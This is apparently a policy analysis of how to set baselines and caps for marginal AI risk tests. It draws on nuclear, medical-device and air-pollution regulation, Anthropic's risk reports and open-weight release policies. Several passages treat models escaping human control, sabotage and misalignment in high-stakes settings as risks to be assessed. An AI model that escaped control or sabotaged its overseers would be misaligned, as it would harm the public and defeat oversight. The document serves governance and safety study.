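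Anthropic has also changed the reference point for its automated research threshold. In May 2025, the threshold was two years of progress in one year, at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, grew 35-fold per year over that period, so the threshold was an increase of about 1,000-fold in one year (35 × 35, rounded down).

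In July 2026 Anthropic replaced the dates with a condition. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling. This reference point doesn't move forward over time, because periods with significant AI help don't qualify. But someone has to decide when the help became significant. METR's reference period runs to October 2025, when many programmers were already using AI agents. If those agents had already sped up Anthropic's research, METR's estimate understates the acceleration relative to research without AI help.

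In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who reports the statement, took METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

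### Reference points in European and Californian rules

Two sets of rules for frontier developers also contain baselines. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lets a company classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The company then doesn't have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk.

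Under the 2025 text, the reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known differences that would be expected to raise the risk. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.

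This is much stricter than the 0.6-point tolerance in the ten-release example. Whether it can drift depends on which reference models a company uses. If a company always uses models from before July 2025, it has something close to a dated snapshot. But a newer model can also serve as a reference once it has completed the full assessment, and the text does not clearly rule out models that skipped the outside evaluation. If those models count, a company could compare each model with the last one and disregard a minor increase every time. Outside scrutiny would then weaken, though the company would still have to assess each model itself.

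California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes risk from information a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model.

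This exclusion resembles a no-AI baseline, because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers. However, the exclusion has no date. Suppose a model explains a dangerous technique in 2026, and a user posts the explanation on a forum. In 2027 another developer could argue that the information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model. The law does not address text that a model wrote and a person published. As more AI output is posted on the web, the exclusion could cover more model output, leaving developers with less to assess.

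The exclusion applies only to information, so it does not cover a model that diagnoses a failed experiment from a photograph, which is help that no web page offers in similar form. Limiting the exclusion to information that was public on a stated date would keep it from expanding as more is published, but developers would then be responsible for facts that scientists published later without any AI. A narrower change would be to remove material written by foundation models from the exclusion, though it is often impossible to tell who or what wrote a web page.

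### Medical devices cleared by comparison

US medical device law is an example of a system where each product can become the reference for the next. Since 1976, manufacturers of many moderate-risk devices have been able to get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually without a clinical trial, by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The older device, called a predicate, may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one.

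*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, which the company recalled in 2010 after too many patients needed further surgery. The chain ran through dozens of earlier devices to hip replacements from before 1976, some of which surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. Each comparison covered a limited set of differences, but nobody had to show in a clinical trial that the final combination worked.

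A faulty device can also remain in the chain. A manufacturer may cite a predicate unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it, so a device that its maker withdrew voluntarily can still support the clearance of new ones. Similarly, an open-weight model stays in a moving baseline even if its developer regrets releasing it. In 2011, an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that clearance by equivalence did not test safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing the system.

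A fixed date would not have worked well for devices, though. The FDA has encouraged manufacturers to use more modern predicates, because a device that merely matches one from decades ago may be much worse than what patients can get today. An old reference point makes the device test easier to pass because medical products tend to improve, but it makes a marginal risk test harder to pass because models have become more useful to attackers. The comparison with devices is therefore good evidence that small differences can add up along a chain, but it does not show that the reference point should stay fixed.

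### Changing the date

The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. This objection applies to a standard that a company never adjusts, but a company could revise the date openly, explain why, and publish the results under both the old and new dates.

Revising a snapshot can defeat its purpose even if the assessor discloses the revision. In the ten-release example, the snapshot stood at 2.0% and the sixth model brought the success rate to 4.0%. If the assessor takes a new snapshot at that point and keeps the 2-point tolerance, the limit rises to 6.0% and models seven to ten all pass, although the original snapshot was meant to stop this series. An assessor who takes a new snapshot whenever the old one starts to block releases is using a moving baseline with bigger steps.

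An assessor can avoid this by updating everything except the AI, as when remeasuring a no-AI success rate each year. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment adds 1 percentage point to every success rate in the example. If the assessor kept the old baseline of 2.0%, they would measure the fifth model, now at 4.5%, as an increase of 2.5 points and refuse it, although AI accounts for only 1.5 of those points. Testing the old models again with the new equipment gives a baseline of 3.0%. The fifth model then passes with an increase of 1.5 points, while the seventh, at 5.5%, still exceeds the limit with an increase of 2.5 points.

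This answers the Forum's objection in principle, but it is getting harder to separate AI's contribution from other progress. AI now helps to design equipment, write software and produce scientific papers, so some of the progress that looks unrelated to AI is partly due to it. An assessor will understate what AI has added if the baseline includes all of that progress, and overstate it if the baseline includes none.

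A snapshot also gets less realistic with each release after its date. Just before the tenth release in the original series, attackers can already reach 5.5%, which is 3.5 points above the snapshot's 2.0% and 4.5 points above the no-AI figure of 1.0%. The snapshot is therefore more realistic than the no-AI figure, but only by the 1 point that the first two models added.

Revisions are at least easy to see when a company publishes them. Anthropic commits to recording every change to its policy in a change log, and its board must approve each one in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company briefs on its models and safeguards. Readers can therefore notice that the threshold for known weapons no longer includes the 2023 baseline. A company with a moving baseline would have no such change to record, because the baseline would shift with every release without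 anyone editing the policy.

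## Adding a ceiling on total risk to the marginal test

A developer can keep a moving baseline, which reflects what attackers can really get today, and still stop the drift by adding a limit on the total. Under this two-part rule, a release has to meet both of these conditions:

- The increase over the best available model is no more than the tolerance (d ≤ T).
- Total risk with the new model available is no more than the cap (R ≤ C).

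In the ten-release example, suppose the tolerance stays at 0.6 percentage points and the cap is a success rate of 5%.

| Release | Success rate with the new model | Increase over the model before | Within the tolerance? | Within the cap? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5 points | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 7 | 4.5% | 0.5 points | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.5 points | Yes | Yes | Passes |
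| 9 | 5.5% | 0.5 points | Yes | No | Refused |

The ninth model would raise the success rate no more than the others did, but it would bring the rate to 5.5%, so its developer has to hold it back. With 200 attempts a year, successful attacks stop at 10 instead of reaching 12. The difference is much bigger in a longer series, since the marginal test alone would allow a success rate of up to 31% after fifty releases.

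A cap without a tolerance would also be a poor rule. The first developer could release a model that raised the success rate from 1% straight to the 5% cap, which would give defenders no time to adjust and leave later developers no room to add risk.

If the no-AI success rate never changes, a 5% cap gives the same results as a no-AI baseline with a tolerance of 4 points. The two rules differ when something other than AI changes the risk. Suppose cheaper laboratory equipment adds 1 point to every success rate. An assessor using a no-AI baseline would remeasure it at 2%, and the eighth model would still pass. Under the cap, the seventh model would fail at 5.5%. The public faces the same number of attacks whatever caused them, though failing the model may seem unfair to its developer, who had nothing to do with the equipment.

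Unlike a no-AI baseline, a cap also works for risks that add up across models, as with the ten models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control. With a 5% cap on the chance that any of them escapes, the first five models pass because they bring the total to 4.9%, but the sixth fails because it would raise the total to 5.9%.

However, the cap has to apply to the harm itself rather than to the success rate. A 5% success rate means 10 successful attacks a year only if there are 200 attempts. If AI leads more people to try and attempts double, the third model, with a 2.5% success rate, already brings successful attacks to 10 a year.

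### Regulatory Guide 1.174

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used a rule with this structure, which it sets out in *Regulatory Guide 1.174*. The guide is for nuclear plant operators who want to change something their license depends on, such as by testing certain valves less often. The first version came out in 1998 and the current one in January 2018. Operators can use other methods to show that a change is acceptable.

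The main measure is core damage frequency, which is how often per year of operation a reactor can expect an accident that damages its core. Operators estimate it with a probabilistic risk assessment. This is a model of what could go wrong, such as a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake, and of how likely the plant's safety systems are to fail at the same time. The permitted increase depends on the plant's total:

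| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the change |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | Acceptable on this measure, whatever the total |
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers it without a calculated total, but if the total may be well above 1 in 10,000, the operator should focus on reducing it |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
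| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can get to safety. A change must meet both sets.

Suppose a change would add 4 in a million to the core damage frequency. A plant with a total of 50 in a million can apply for it, but a plant at 120 in a million normally can't, because its total already exceeds the ceiling of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000).

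The guide improves on the simple two-part rule by requiring more evidence for larger increases in risk. An operator has to calculate the total risk only if the change adds a noticeable amount. This saves work, because the total is harder to estimate than the increase. The NRC notes that assessing the change alone involves fewer uncertain modeling choices, since the change usually affects only part of the plant.

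The exemption for very small increases could bring the drift back. Fifty changes that each added 0.9 in a million would together add 45 in a million, almost half the limit. The NRC therefore wants operators to track accumulated changes. Ideally, the risk model already includes every earlier change. If it doesn't, the operator has to list the changes it has submitted for approval but not yet modeled, with the calculated effect of each. An operator whose figures come close to a limit should also discuss the cumulative effect of its past changes, the trend in the total, and whether it could make the change with less added risk.

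Operators may bundle several changes into one request, including some that raise risk and some that lower it. But the NRC doesn't want them to use a lower risk from rare events, such as earthquakes, to offset a higher risk from fairly likely ones, such as a ruptured steam generator tube.

The NRC calls the lines between the bands intentionally blurry and keeps some discretion near them. Besides meeting the limits, a change must preserve the plant's safety margins and its layers of backup protection, which guard against failures that nobody thought to include in the model.

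### What a reactor has that AI lacks

A reactor has one operator, who knows about every change to the plant and can add up the effects. The total risk of a biological attack depends on every developer's models, on open-weight models that nobody controls any longer, and on the attackers, so no AI company could draw up the kind of list of past changes that the NRC asks for.

Nuclear operators and regulators also largely agree on how to calculate the risk. They have a common standard for risk assessments, independent experts who review them, and records of how often pumps and valves fail. Even so, the NRC accepts that current methods can't explicitly measure how a plant's management affects its risk. Unlike a model of equipment failures, an AI risk model would have to predict the behavior of people who change their plans when a safeguard stops them.

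The limit of 1 in 10,000 also applies to each reactor separately. If a country had 100 reactors, all at the limit, it could expect a core damage accident about once a century, and building another 100 like them would double the rate without breaking the rule. The guide is therefore a good precedent for preventing drift at one plant, but it does not cap the risk from the whole industry. Similarly, if each AI company had its own cap, total risk could still grow with the number of companies.

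### Setting a cap

A cap needs both a probability and a severity. Koessler and colleagues give an example from the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI cap could set limits for several levels of severity, with a lower permitted probability for deadlier events.

Choosing the numbers mostly requires value judgments about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these choices. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by model capabilities instead of by probability and severity.

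Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that sets a limit directly on risk in advance has less opportunity to persuade itself later that whatever risk it faces is acceptable. It can also change its safety measures as better ones appear, provided the risk stays below the limit. But they consider current risk estimates too unreliable for a strict rule, which would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk limits mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying on those thresholds for most decisions. A rule that mechanically applied both a marginal test and a ceiling on total risk would go further than they advise.

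In the ten-release example, their approach could work like this:

1. A regulator limits successful attacks to 10 a year.
2. Researchers build a risk model. Here it is simply the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so with 200 attempts the limit is a success rate of 5%.
3. They find out how well a model would have to score on a set of tests to bring attackers to 5%.
4. That score becomes the capability threshold, and any model above it needs stronger safeguards or stays unreleased.

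Developers then need to measure only the score, but the threshold is correct only as long as the risk model is accurate. If attempts doubled to 400, the threshold would have to fall to the level of the third model, and developers who looked only at test scores would not notice that it needed to change. A capability threshold also applies to one model at a time, so it would not account for risks that add up across models.

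In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) suggest using several levels of risk instead of a single limit. Their memo came from an expert meeting organized by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A developer would sort its systems into tiers by expected harm, perhaps from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", and each tier would have safety measures chosen in advance. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For relatively insignificant harm, the figures are 85% and 95%.

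They think numbers work best for cybersecurity. Attacks are common, existing systems record many of them, and AI will probably cause minor damage in poorly defended systems before it causes major damage in well-defended ones. An assessor could therefore correct the estimates before the major damage occurred. For risks where the margin of error is too large, such as loss of control, they recommend written scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as lower tiers. If scenarios don't work either, they would use capability thresholds.

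Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively, while most discussion concerns the procedures of individual companies. Their tiers don't solve this problem, because each tier applies to a single system. But the tiers could help if companies used the same units, because a government could then start to add up their estimates.

### A forecast of total risk

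The Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate total risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put this risk at 0.3% a year. The median rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With AI that capable, it fell back to 0.4% if developers kept such models closed and well protected against misuse and companies had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Over ten years, 0.3% a year amounts to about a 3% chance of such an epidemic, and 1.5% a year to about 14%.

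On these figures, if a government had set a cap of 1% a year, AI at that level would have exceeded it without the extra protections and met it with them. The cap would then have been a reason to introduce the protections, not necessarily to ban the models.

But the figures are medians of people's opinions, and such epidemics are so rare that there is almost nothing to check them against. Most of the experts also expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, yet tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. People who misjudged the speed of AI progress by at least five years may also have misjudged its effect on epidemics. The estimates are good enough to suggest which protections would matter most, but not to distinguish a total risk of 0.9% from one of 1.1%.

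### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the overall risk from its models, but no level of overall risk obliges it to stop.

Anthropic's earlier policy came closer to a cap on total risk, though it used capability thresholds instead of a number. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version listed the protections needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time.

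Anthropic gave up that approach in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. In the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it explains that total risk depends on many developers, and that if one stopped to add protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

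Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a Risk Report that it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and some that it uses only internally. For every type of threat, Anthropic assesses what it calls "absolute risk", meaning the risk that remains after its safeguards. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because it leaves out attacks by people who use other companies' models or no AI at all. Anthropic then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks.

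Anthropic considers marginal risk afterward. It may conclude that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk but go ahead partly because its own models add little to it. In that case it must also report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

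Anthropic's policy is almost the reverse of the two-part rule, under which a high total blocks a release that adds little. In Anthropic's policy, a high total leads to more disclosure and a higher level of approval, but the small addition can still justify the release. The only delays the company commits to depend on what its competitors are doing, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, changing definitions, outside review and the rules on redaction, but did not add a limit on total risk.

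The reported ratings have been low, though some have risen. Two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic described the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In its first Risk Report, later in February, it rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported the conclusion.

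The second report, published in August, raised the rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and rated no category higher, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also made its February assessment of known biological and chemical weapons less favorable. The Next Web reports that the company had discovered that its bioweapon filters had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The February estimate was too favorable because of a fault Anthropic did not know about. Any estimate of total risk can go wrong this way, even one with a confidence interval, because the interval covers only the uncertainties someone has thought of.

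Anthropic's risk reports rate risk in words, which are hard to compare with a cap, although Anthropic (2026) described the reports as quantifying risk when it introduced them. The case on misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026) for August is a chain of claims with verbal probabilities. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that testers have missed is "very unlikely", and another is that the company's protections are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the protections have a 40% chance of failing. The risk is then 0.4% if "very unlikely" means 1%, but 2% if it means 5%. Readers could not tell whether the company had met a cap of 1%.

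Outsiders can partly check the assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR also had access to extensive unpublished data. If a rating could stop a release, the company would have a much stronger reason to keep it low, so reviewers would need that wider access for every assessment, and the company should have no veto over what they write.

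A company can also pause releases without a cap. As Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This is a significant step, but the company decides both when the pause starts and when it ends. Under a cap, outsiders would know in advance what had to happen before releases could resume.

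### Deciding with a poor estimate

The most serious objection to a cap is that nobody can measure total risk well. This matters most when the estimated risk is close to the cap. If the cap is 5% and assessors put the risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, they don't need a better estimate. If they put it between 1% and 10%, the result depends on whether the developer has to prove that the risk is below 5% or show only that it could be.

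The NRC's guide takes a middle course by having operators compare the mean of the possible values with the limit. Suppose an assessor thinks the true total is equally likely to be 1%, 3% or 11%. The middle value, 3%, is well below a 5% cap, but the mean is exactly 5% because it takes the 11% possibility into account. Operators must also show that other reasonable assumptions would not change the result, and provide more detail the closer they are to a limit.

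This works only if experts can agree on which assumptions are reasonable. That seems achievable in cybersecurity, where frequent small incidents provide evidence. With a numerical cap on the risk of engineered pandemics or loss of control, people would mostly argue about which estimate to believe instead of whether to release a model. In those areas, the best available substitute is probably a capability threshold that regulators set well below the cap.

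The marginal test also has this problem. An increase of 0.5 percentage points may be tolerable if the success rate is 1% and intolerable if it is 40%. Anyone who accepts the increase without looking at the total is assuming the total is low enough, and a rough estimate of the total would at least make that assumption explicit.

### Who answers for the total

No company controls total risk or has all the information needed to estimate it. A developer could stay well within its own tolerance while a rival uses up the rest of the risk the ceiling allows. The developer may not know this, because it can't see the rival's tests or how many attackers the police are following.

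This is a good reason not to leave the cap to companies, but governments already limit the harm that many firms cause together, as with air pollution. Caputo and colleagues suggest that public bodies such as AI safety institutes supply information on attackers and defenses, while companies supply the results of their capability tests. A regulator could combine the two and publish an estimate of the total for every developer to use when applying the two-part rule. Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough, and that countries harmonize their standards.

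A single country could cap the risk only from models covered by its own laws. If a foreign company published the weights of a more dangerous model, total risk would rise. The regulator would know about the rise and could respond with better defenses, but it could not guarantee that total risk stayed below the cap.

### Above the cap

Suppose a company not bound by the rules publishes the weights of the ninth model. The success rate is now 5.5%, and nobody can withdraw the model. Read literally, the two-part rule would block every new release, even a safer replacement for a chatbot that millions of people already use, because the total would exceed the cap whether or not any new model was released.

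The NRC's approach avoids this. A change that clearly reduces risk is acceptable however high the plant's total risk is, and when the total seems too high, the operator should focus on lowering it. Similarly, while total risk is above the cap, an AI rule could allow only releases that add no risk.

It would still need a way to bring the total down, which a ceiling alone doesn't provide. This is why Alaga and Chen want developers to prepare to reduce aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the example, withdrawing the eighth model or adding stricter refusals to it would achieve nothing as long as attackers can download the ninth. Better defenses could help. If DNA screening and faster software repairs cut every success rate by a fifth, the rate would fall from 5.5% to 4.4%. The tenth model would then raise it to 4.8% and could pass.

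Tiers would let a regulator plan these steps in advance. At a success rate of 3%, for example, companies that sell synthetic DNA might have to screen every order. At 4%, developers might have to check the identity of anyone who uses a model for advanced biology. At 5%, releases that add risk would stop. Defenses can take years to build, so if work on them began only at 5%, the total could stay above the cap until they were ready.

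## What fixed reference points ask of developers who release later

Suppose four models in the ten-release example have come out and the attack's success rate stands at 3.0%. A company that ignores the rules then publishes the weights of a model that raises the rate to 4.5%. A developer that follows the rules has just finished a model that is equally useful to attackers. Releasing it would leave the success rate at 4.5%, but that is 3.5 percentage points higher than attackers could achieve without AI.

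| Rule | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moving baseline, tolerance of 0.6 points | No increase over the best available model | Passes |
| No-AI baseline, tolerance of 2 points | 3.5 points above the no-AI rate of 1.0% | Refused |
| Snapshot taken at 2.0%, tolerance of 2 points | 2.5 points above the snapshot | Refused |
| Tolerance of 0.6 points with a 5% cap | No increase, and a total of 4.5% | Passes |

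The model passes under the cap only because the industry had 2 points left before the breach. It now has 0.5, enough for one ordinary release. If the cap had been 4%, the total would already exceed it, and the second developer would need an exception for releases that add no risk, like the one in the NRC's guide.

Under the other two reference points, the second developer must withhold its model because of a risk it did not create and cannot remove.

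### Refusing a release and requiring safeguards

An anchor can show that a model is too dangerous to release as it is, but a regulator still has to decide what the developer must do. With 200 attempts a year, the rule breaker's model leads to 9 successful attacks. That number stays the same whether the second developer keeps its model off the market or sells it as an online service with refusals, monitoring and identity checks that limit attackers to a 3.0% success rate. The online service, however, gives customers access to the model.

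Neither choice lowers the number of attacks while anyone can download the rule breaker's weights. The safeguards are still worth having because a second model almost always adds some risk. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Suppose the rule breaker's model needs a room full of servers and the second one runs on a laptop. If attempts then rise from 200 to 300 a year, successful attacks rise from 9 to 13.5 at the same success rate. A cap on successful attacks would catch this increase, which a comparison of test scores would miss.

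A sensible rule would therefore let the second developer release its model with safeguards, and block the release only if the developer couldn't show that the safeguards work.

This helps open-weight developers much less, because they can't monitor people running their own copies or add access controls later. Their most durable safeguard is filtering hazardous material out of the data before training. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore dangerous abilities far better than models patched afterward, with no loss on unrelated tasks. But users can still supply the missing material through a search tool, and a developer that learns of the breach after finishing its model would have to retrain it. Filtering is probably also harder for hacking than for virology, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skills.

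For many open-weight developers, then, requiring safeguards amounts to banning them from publishing the weights. They could offer the model online instead, but that doesn't work for a hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere, or a user without a reliable internet connection.

### How the burden falls

How much room earlier developers use up under a cap depends on the kind of risk. If attackers use only the most useful model, then once the eighth model has brought their success rate to the 5% cap, another company can still release an equally dangerous model, because it doesn't raise the rate. No company, including the leaders, can release a more dangerous one.

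Newcomers do worse when a cap applies to the combined risk of all models. If each model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, for example, a 5% cap blocks the sixth, even if its developer was just as careful as the others. The first five can stay on the market, and one company could even own them all, since the cap doesn't divide the allowed risk among developers.

Newcomers also have to pay for evidence about their models' risk, and even a trial as large as Active Site's can be inconclusive. A large company can spread the cost of such trials, and of the staff who monitor misuse, over many models and customers, but a start-up with one model can't. Developers that released before the rule existed paid none of these costs, and a snapshot baseline includes whatever risk their models had already added.

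This gives established companies a reason to support strict anchors with a late date. Competition between countries could also suffer. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if the United States gave up on open-weight models, Chinese ones would spread further and safety risks would worsen. Hedlin also thinks the US and Chinese governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if companies in both countries published frontier weights, because their commitments would be comparable.

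These are good arguments against a rule that binds only one country's open-weight developers, but weaker ones against fixed reference points in general, because a government can reduce the cost of complying without loosening the limit. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay developers that deliver open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety. The proposal is meant to strengthen American open models, but the money could also cover a newcomer's trials and data filtering.

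### Exempting latecomers

The simplest way to help the second developer is to exempt any model that is no more dangerous than one already available, but then a single breach would raise the limit for everyone. The limit would rise from 3.0% under the no-AI rule to 4.5%, and even the developer that broke the rule could legally release another model at that level. Companies that wanted a looser rule would have little reason to report a rival's breach, because they would benefit from it. Such an exemption would apply the reasoning behind competitor clauses to a whole industry.

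But refusing the second developer rewards the rule breaker too, because it becomes the only supplier of models at the 4.5% level. Customers who want the most capable model must buy from it, unless someone else can build one that is just as good at ordinary work without the dangerous abilities. Only a penalty on the rule breaker, such as a large fine or a ban on its next release, removes the reward, and penalties like these are hard to impose on a company in another country.

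A regulator could adopt a narrower exemption that allows models matching the 4.5% model, requires safeguards on them, and leaves the anchor where it was. A model that would bring the success rate to 5.0% would still count as 4 points above no AI, and its developer would have to hold it back. Total risk could then rise with each new breach, but legal releases would not raise it further. The regulator would also need to check whether the new model makes attacks cheaper or easier to attempt, as in the laptop example.

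### Clean air permits

Since 1977, US air pollution law has had to divide limited room for additional pollution among newcomers. The Prevention of Significant Deterioration program requires a permit before anyone builds a large new plant in an area where the air already meets national standards. Without the program, companies could keep building in a clean area until pollution reached the legal limit.

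The program combines a dated baseline with a cap. The baseline is the area's pollution level on a particular date, and the law allows a limited rise above it, called an increment. For nitrogen dioxide, the increment in most areas is 25 micrograms per cubic meter, averaged over a year. Total nitrogen dioxide must also stay below the national standard of about 100 micrograms.

The first company to submit a complete permit application fixes the baseline date for its area. It can't include its new plant's pollution in the baseline, because that pollution counts against the increment. Pollution from other large plants also counts if their construction began after a set national date, even if that was before the first application. From the baseline date on, added pollution from growth in traffic and small businesses counts against the increment too.

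Suppose pollution in an area is at 60 micrograms when the first company applies. The increment allows it to rise to 85. The first plant adds 15 micrograms, which leaves 10. A second company whose plant would also add 15 must either cut its emissions by a third or arrange for an existing plant nearby to cut its own. A third company can't add any pollution unless somebody reduces theirs. If the area had started at 90 micrograms, the increment alone would allow 115, but the national standard would stop the rise at 100.

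States have mostly let companies use the increment on a first-come, first-served basis, so later applicants often face a harder task. They may also need better equipment, because every applicant must install the best available pollution controls, however much room is left, and those controls tend to improve over time. Many older plants were exempt from this requirement unless their owners substantially modified them. Economists have long argued that this exemption kept dirty plants running longer, because any replacement had to meet the new standard. An AI rule that tested only new models could similarly keep an old, poorly protected chatbot on sale.

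If pollution exceeds the increment, though, the state has to revise its plan to correct this, and it can require cuts from plants that already have permits.

The program also has a gap that resembles the drift in marginal risk tests. Regulators have commonly treated a plant as not contributing to a breach of the nitrogen dioxide standard if it adds less than 1 microgram to the yearly average, but enough such plants could together make the breach considerably worse.

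For AI, the precedent works best for risks that add up, as pollution does. It is less useful against a developer that breaks the rules, because published weights can't be recalled and the share of the allowed risk they use can't be recovered. If a company builds a plant without a permit and uses most of the allowed increase in pollution, a regulator can shut the plant down and the air recovers.

### Three open-weight policies

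Three documents from 2026 deal with parts of this problem, although none of them follows any of the anchored rules in the table.

Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in July. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that neither was among the most capable frontier models, so the company mainly considered whether the weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. OpenAI had made a similar comparison for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case abilities. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

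The company describes such a finding as "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether people could misuse existing abilities more easily because Inkling was accessible, easy to customize, and able to handle images and sound. This addition is useful because it covers the laptop example. But the company still compared Inkling with the open models available at the time. A developer that reasoned this way would publish the second 4.5% model as long as it was no easier to misuse than the first.

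DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk management policy on December 3. The next day, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* that the company had removed the document from its website, so it is unclear whether the policy still stands.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model of the time and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control:

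- **L1** models are weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish their weights under its standard procedures.
- **L2** models match or beat the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must check them against its "red lines", which describe unacceptable outcomes, put protections in place, test the model without its online filters, and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
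- **L3** models match or beat the leading closed ones. DeepSeek can publish their weights only if the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines.

This policy is stricter than the usual marginal test. The second 4.5% model would be at least L2 because it matches the strongest open model, so DeepSeek would have to check it against the red lines even though it adds nothing to the success rate.

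A slightly weaker model would face much lighter requirements. Suppose a red line corresponds to a success rate of 4%. A model at 4.4% is over the line, but because it is weaker than the rule breaker's model, it counts as L1 and doesn't need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek might still withhold it, because the company tests every open-weight candidate without filters and says it won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Requiring the red-line analysis at all three levels would be safer.

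The policy also requires DeepSeek to record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, as Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Few developers have committed to recording both. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than numerical limits, so a high cumulative figure would not automatically block a release.

ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek approves online services and published weights separately. The company could therefore sell the 4.5% model online with safeguards while withholding the weights.

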